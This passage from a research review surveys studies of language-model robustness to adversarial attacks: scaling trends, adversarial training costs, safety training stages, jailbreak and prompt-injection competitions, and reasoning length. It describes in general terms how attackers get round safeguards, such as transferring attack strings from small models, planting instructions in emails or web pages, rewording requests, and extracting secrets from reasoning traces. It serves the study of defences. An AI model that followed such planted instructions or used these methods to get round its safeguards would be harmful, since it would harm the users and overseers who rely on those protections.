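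The Qwen2.5 chat models were an exception, because the larger ones were better at refusing harmful requests under attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which these models had received before release and the classifiers had not. If they are right, the chat models' improvement with size is evidence about scale combined with a defence. Part of the trend may have a simpler cause, which is that many of the smallest chat model's refusals were marginal and a weak attack could reverse them. Even without an attack, that model refused little more than half of the harmful requests.

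### Language models trained against attacks

The researchers then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they added 200 new attacked examples to a pool and trained on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool. They favoured recent examples and those the model still handled poorly. They also lengthened the attacks from 8 search steps to 64 during training, because attacks of a fixed length soon stopped working. To limit the difference in compute between models, they trained the smallest for 60 rounds and the largest for five.

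A small amount of adversarial training made the models much harder to attack. Without it, an attack that used 0.0001% of a Pythia spam filter's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. With more rounds of training, its success rate fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same or improved, whereas the image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures fell.

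Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes more compute on a larger model, and the total was higher. In the first version of the study, eight rounds on a model of 17.6 million parameters gave better protection than four rounds on one of 44.7 million, with slightly less compute. A larger model is therefore the better choice when people have to write the attacks by hand, and a smaller one when a program generates them and compute is the constraint.

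In 2024, Howe and colleagues reported that larger models end up more robust after many rounds of adversarial training. In the final version of the paper, they instead reported that models of all sizes improve at about the same rate. A larger model that starts with an advantage keeps it but does not extend it.

Defenders rarely know in advance which attack they will face, so the researchers tested the trained models on attacks that were not used in training. In one, the attacker's tokens appeared 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end. On spam, the large Pythia models kept most of their resistance, while some small ones stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, training did not reliably protect models of any size. This fits the suggestion in FAR.AI's 2024 summary that large models learn something like "if the final 10 tokens look fishy, just ignore them". Such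 a rule would still work if the tokens moved a little, but not if they moved to the beginning.

The two versions report opposite results for models trained on a weak attack and tested on a strong one. In the 2024 version, training on random tokens helped models with more than 100 million parameters resist the gradient-based attack, while smaller ones struggled. In the final version, attack success against small models fell from over 95% to under 75%, and larger models gained little. The authors suspect that the larger models had already learned the simple lessons available from random tokens. The reversal makes it hard to claim that size reliably helps a defence carry over to new attacks.

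### The price of attack and defence

A larger model costs more to defend, but it also costs more to attack, because the attacker has to run the model at every step of the search. To compare the two costs, Howe and colleagues plotted them against each other for each model. The horizontal axis shows the compute spent on adversarial training. The vertical axis shows the compute an attacker then needs to reach a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope *s* means

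$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

At a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute would double the attack compute needed. The slopes in the study were all below 1. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, doubling the defence compute would multiply the attack compute needed by 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.41, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more than 2% of the time. To double the attack compute needed, the defender would have to use four times as much compute. The slopes were even lower when the attacker used a method or position that the training had not covered.

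The slope shows whether the attacker or the defender gains when both use more compute, but the plot can't show who is ahead overall because it measures their compute differently. The attacker's figure is the compute needed to attack a single input with a 2% chance of success, so one success would take about 50 inputs on average. The defender's figure is the compute used once to protect the model on every input it will ever receive.

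### Can size favour the defender?

Despite these slopes, Howe and colleagues suggest that larger adversarially trained models might give defenders the advantage in the long run. Each slope describes one model, and a developer can also move to a bigger one. In their plots, bigger models tended to require more attack compute for a given amount of defence. If that continues, attack will eventually take more compute than defence.

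Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, provides a partial test. In a preregistered analysis, Canale used the study's public data on Pythia classifiers to measure how much adversarial training it takes to bring attack success under 10%. The compute needed grows with model size *N* as *N*<sup>0.60</sup>, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much compute for defence. Its pretraining takes ten times as much, so defence makes up a smaller share of the developer's compute as models grow.

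That supports the defender's half of the prediction. For the attacker, a search with a fixed number of steps takes ten times as much compute on a model ten times as large. If four times the defence compute is enough to resist such a search, the balance shifts towards the defender. But much of that shift would come from the compute needed to run large models, and only some from their being harder to fool. Larger undefended Pythia models took more search steps to break, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. An attacker who could find a working string on a small model and reuse it on a large one would avoid most of the extra compute.

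The exponent also may not hold for much larger models. The number of training rounds fell from 60 to five as models grew, so the trend may not be due to size alone. Canale also proves that if the work of defence is a sum of several parts, each growing at its own rate, a fit to small models will underestimate the growth at large sizes, where the fastest-growing part dominates. Finally, a bug undercounted the compute of attacks on the spam filter built from the largest model, which has 11.6 billion parameters, and the FAR.AI team rescaled the figure by hand to match the proportions seen at other sizes. The correction is reasonable, but the largest model matters most for an extrapolation.

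The prediction is also about classifiers, which give one of two answers. The researchers tested the chat models only as released, without adversarially training them. They studied a single defence, while AI companies usually combine several, such as separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs. A method that used less compute to find attacked examples for training could also change the slopes. Howe and colleagues think methods that alter a model's internal signals directly, instead of searching for words, might shift them in the defender's favour.

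## Chat models and agents: size, safety training and reasoning time

In the FAR.AI scaling study, larger chat models resisted attacks better, probably because of safety training, which follows pretraining and teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have since measured how much harder this protection makes an attack, and how much of the protection comes from model size.

### Three sizes of one model

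In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests and three attacks that differ widely in how much compute they use. They measured the average compute per request that each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests, and the share of requests on which it succeeded within ten queries. The table gives compute in trillions of FLOPs (floating-point operations).

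| What the attacker needs | Compute, 0.5B | Compute, 3B | Compute, 7B | Success, 0.5B | Success, 3B | Success, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| A second language model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Only the ability to send prompts | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Most of the protection that size gives against the most compute-intensive attack comes from larger models taking more compute to run. The attack needs 20 times as much compute against a model with 14 times as many parameters. Each step takes the equivalent of about 130 runs of the target, and each run takes 14 times as much compute on the larger model. The attacker therefore needs about 1.4 times as many steps (20/14).

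The split is approximate because each step also includes a fixed amount of compute for a judge model, which checks whether the attack has worked. The least compute-intensive attack has totals so low that the judge can use at most about 8 trillion FLOPs per query. At that upper limit, the compute per step would rise about ninefold and the number of steps would roughly double. The larger model is therefore harder to break, but only by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2.

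An attacker can also choose the method that needs the least compute. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack that only sends prompts reaches 50% success with about 6% of the compute that the most compute-intensive attack needs. With the prompt-only attack, the largest model takes only 2.8 times as much compute to attack as the smallest.

The drop in success from 99% to 73% may also overstate the benefit of size. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted every harmful request that a model answered, including any it would have answered without an attack. The FAR.AI study found that the smallest model answers many such requests without an attack.

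Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested whether an attack prepared on a small model works on a larger one. Attack strings found on the 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 15% of requests against Qwen3, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. Spending more compute on the small model soon stopped raising the success rate, so it did not make up for the difference between the two models.

### Later training can undo earlier gains

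The same team also held size fixed and varied the training. Tulu 3 is an openly documented model with 8 billion parameters, and its developers released a version from each stage of training. All three attacks succeeded on every request against the pretrained version. After the next stage, which trained the model on example conversations, the most resource-intensive attack succeeded on 31% of requests and the least resource-intensive on 50%.

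Two more training stages made the model easier to attack. In the first, it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and in the second, from tasks with checkable solutions. The more demanding attack's success rate rose to 52% and then 54%, and the less demanding attack's rose to 67% and then 90%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the pairs included few attacks, and that rewarding checkable solutions can make careful refusals a lower priority. These stages mainly serve purposes other than safety, but developers usually release the model produced by the last one.

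Safety training can also protect a model against one attack and make it more vulnerable to another. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was tested with and without extra safety training by reinforcement learning. The extra training cut the success rate of the attack that uses a second language model from 98% to 75%, and barely changed the rate for the attack that needs the least compute. But it raised the success rate of the attack that uses the model's parameters from 36% to 67%, probably because the safety training used prompts in natural language, while this attack produces strings that no person would write.

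The success rate of the most resource-intensive attack differed by 26 percentage points between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, but by 69 points between two training stages of a Tulu 3 model whose size did not change.

### Two opposed theories

Two theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions about size. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They analyse a greatly simplified transformer with a single layer. Each task is to predict a number from *d* inputs using a hidden weighted sum, and an attacker may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ. They derive a limit on the worst-case error:

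$$\text{error} \;\le\; \text{error without attack} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Here *m* is the dimension of an attention head (the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another), *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. If the term with *m* dominates, the shift a model can tolerate grows with the square root of *m*, so heads four times as large allow twice the shift. But the term with ρ² does not shrink as *m* grows, so with a fixed number of examples, the tolerance this formula guarantees must eventually level off.

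Head dimension is also a poor measure of overall size. The researchers tested 21 real models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, whose head dimensions ranged only from 64 to 128. They mislabelled some of the examples in the prompt and measured the largest share of wrong labels at which a model still scored 70%. With eight examples, this share was 44% for the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model, 51% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 59% for the 3-billion one. With four examples, it was slightly higher for the 3-billion model (60%) than for the 7-billion one (57%).

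Shares above 50% are hard to interpret as robust learning, because a model that still answers correctly when most of the examples are wrong must be relying on what it already knew. These shares also exceed the highest share that Zhang and colleagues describe testing. Across all 21 models, tolerance correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on correctly labelled prompts, so the trend may mostly reflect that some models were better at the task.

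Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, argue instead that performance on security tasks peaks at a middle size. Their tasks involve recognizing malicious inputs, such as a web request that contains an attack. A small model knows too little to judge the request. A large one knows normal data so well that its early layers correct the anomaly, much as a reader passes over a misprint, and the later layers lose the evidence. For a model with *N* parameters, they write the usable information as

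$$U(N) = K(N)\cdot R(N)$$

where *K* is the model's knowledge of normal data, which rises with size, and *R* is the share of the information about the attack that survives the correction, which falls.

They assume this product instead of deriving it, and a rising quantity multiplied by a falling one doesn't necessarily peak in the middle. Their argument that *R* falls also assumes that later layers receive only the corrected input, but real transformers carry the original signal forward alongside each layer's changes.

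Tan and colleagues' results may also have explanations other than model size. In the Pythia models, the internal representations of normal and malicious requests moved closer together as size increased. But the researchers compared layers with the same number, and the eighth layer, for example, comes relatively earlier in a deeper model. In a separate test of 12 current models, security scores were highest at a middle size, but those models, unlike the Pythia models, were not all trained in the same way on the same data.

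The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because correcting a damaged input helps a model that has to answer anyway but harms one that has to notice the damage. Neither theory covers whether a chat model refuses a harmful request under attack.

Reward models score the answers of chat models during training, so a chat model can learn to exploit their mistakes. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The attacker edited a bad answer until it outscored a good one. One of the three editing methods required access to the model's parameters, and it succeeded in 86% of cases on the smallest model, 68% on the middle one and 88% on the largest. The middle model also did best against the other two methods. A fourth attack, which needs very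 little compute, worked more often as size increased, but its success rate rose only from 0.5% to 2.0%.

Three models are too few to establish the peak at a middle size that this result may suggest, and the largest was built on an earlier generation of Meta's Llama models than the other two. Still, the result shows that a bigger and more accurate reward model can be easier to fool.

### Deployed systems

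The *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, covers models that companies released up to October 2025. It plots their robustness against their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² is 0.097, so differences in capability, as measured by GPQA, account for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

AISI's experts found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, but some took far more work than others. AISI attributes most of this variation to the effort that companies put into their defences. For two models released six months apart, finding a method that worked across many requests about biological misuse took 10 minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other. Several companies had added layers of protection before the later tests. A single model could also be well defended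 on biology and much weaker on other subjects. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated that finding a reliable way past the safeguards of four leading models would cost an attacker from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The robustness figures behind AISI's correlation come from a public competition held in March and April 2025 and described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents used 22 models and had simulated tools for tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, including some against every model. The organizers then tested 19 models on a benchmark of the best attacks. Most of the models broke nearly all of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

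More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also describes GPT-4.5 as more capable than GPT-4o and about ten times as large, but it was not correspondingly more robust.

Gray Swan AI, which hosted this competition, ran another on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus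 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success rates was −0.31, which gives an R² of about 0.096, almost the same as AISI's figure. With only 13 models, a correlation this large could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

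Within the Claude family, robustness did rise with capability. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

Even the lowest of these rates leaves a serious risk. Opus failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and for every model the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But the attackers could see the agent's whole conversation before they wrote their instructions, which real attackers can rarely do.

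### Capability is not size

Both competitions compare capability with robustness because developers rarely publish parameter counts. A GPQA score is a rough substitute for size. It also depends on a model's data, its training methods and how long it reasons, so a small recent model can outscore a much larger old one. Anthropic has not published sizes even for the three models in the Claude comparison, and their training may also differ.

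The effect of size is also hard to isolate because companies test and release a model together with its filters and monitoring models, and when an attack fails, any of these may have stopped it. Size will appear to bring robustness if a company reserves its best safeguards for its largest model. A company that releases a very capable model with weak safeguards could hide a real benefit of size. AISI also points out that a capable model may become easier to attack if its monitor does not improve too, because the monitor may not be able to interpret everything the main model does.

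The weak correlations are therefore compatible with some benefit from size, provided it is small compared with the differences between developers.

### Time to reason

Developers can also give a model more inference-time compute, which it uses to reason before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. Boaz Barak, one of the lead authors, had disputed Branwen's claim that robustness improves with scale. The paper still holds that more pretraining compute alone has brought little or no robustness, but presents longer reasoning as a more promising use of compute.

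The researchers only had the models reason for longer, without training them against the attacks or telling them what to expect. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker controlled and used to try to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had more resources, but for any fixed amount of resources, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests in which the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained the attacker's instructions.

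Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, and the three middle levels differed little from one another. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Longer reasoning thus about doubled the number of attempts testers needed, a much smaller effect than in the arithmetic tests.

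The main exception was requests that might or might not break a rule. An automated attacker that could freely rephrase harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Often it had found a wording that the model's rules arguably allowed, and longer reasoning does not help if the rule is unclear. Zaremba and colleagues also found that some attacks at first became more successful as reasoning increased, probably because a model needs some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions at all. An attacker can also try to make the model reason less, though a developer can monitor for unusually short reasoning.

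Results from other models are mixed. In the 2025 competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning had almost no effect on o3-mini's robustness. Dziemian and colleagues switched reasoning off for most of their models, but they compared two versions of Kimi K2 on a set of attacks that had already worked on at least one model. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the reasoning version and 35% of the time against the other.

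Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, varying the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With the shortest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in its input about 35% of the time and kept a secret in its prompt around 60% of the time. With the longest, those rates rose to 75% and 80%. The prompts explicitly told the models to resist such attempts, so longer reasoning gave them more chance to apply that instruction. For harmful requests, where the rules are less clear, extra reasoning again made little difference.

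The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the reasoning. They now counted a failure whenever the reasoning itself contained the secret, the planted instruction or harmful content, whatever the final answer was. By this measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. The explanation is partly arithmetic. If each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something harmful, then the chance of at least one such token in *L* tokens is

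$$P \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

With an illustrative *p* of 0.0001, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on the attack. A secret is exposed as soon as the attacker reads it, but a planted instruction that appears only in the reasoning may do no harm if the model then ignores it. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution. Wu and colleagues note that some models use tools while they reason, so they could act on a planted instruction before answering, and that attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal hidden reasoning.

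Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning uses more computation for every answer. The two may work best together. Tavish McDonald and colleagues proposed in October 2025 that extra reasoning mainly helps models that are already robust. Results from the 2025 competition loosely fit this proposal, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the most robust models and gained slightly from reasoning, while o3-mini was among the more vulnerable and gained almost nothing. But such small differences in two models are weak evidence, and Kimi K2 seems to have benefited from reasoning without being especially robust.
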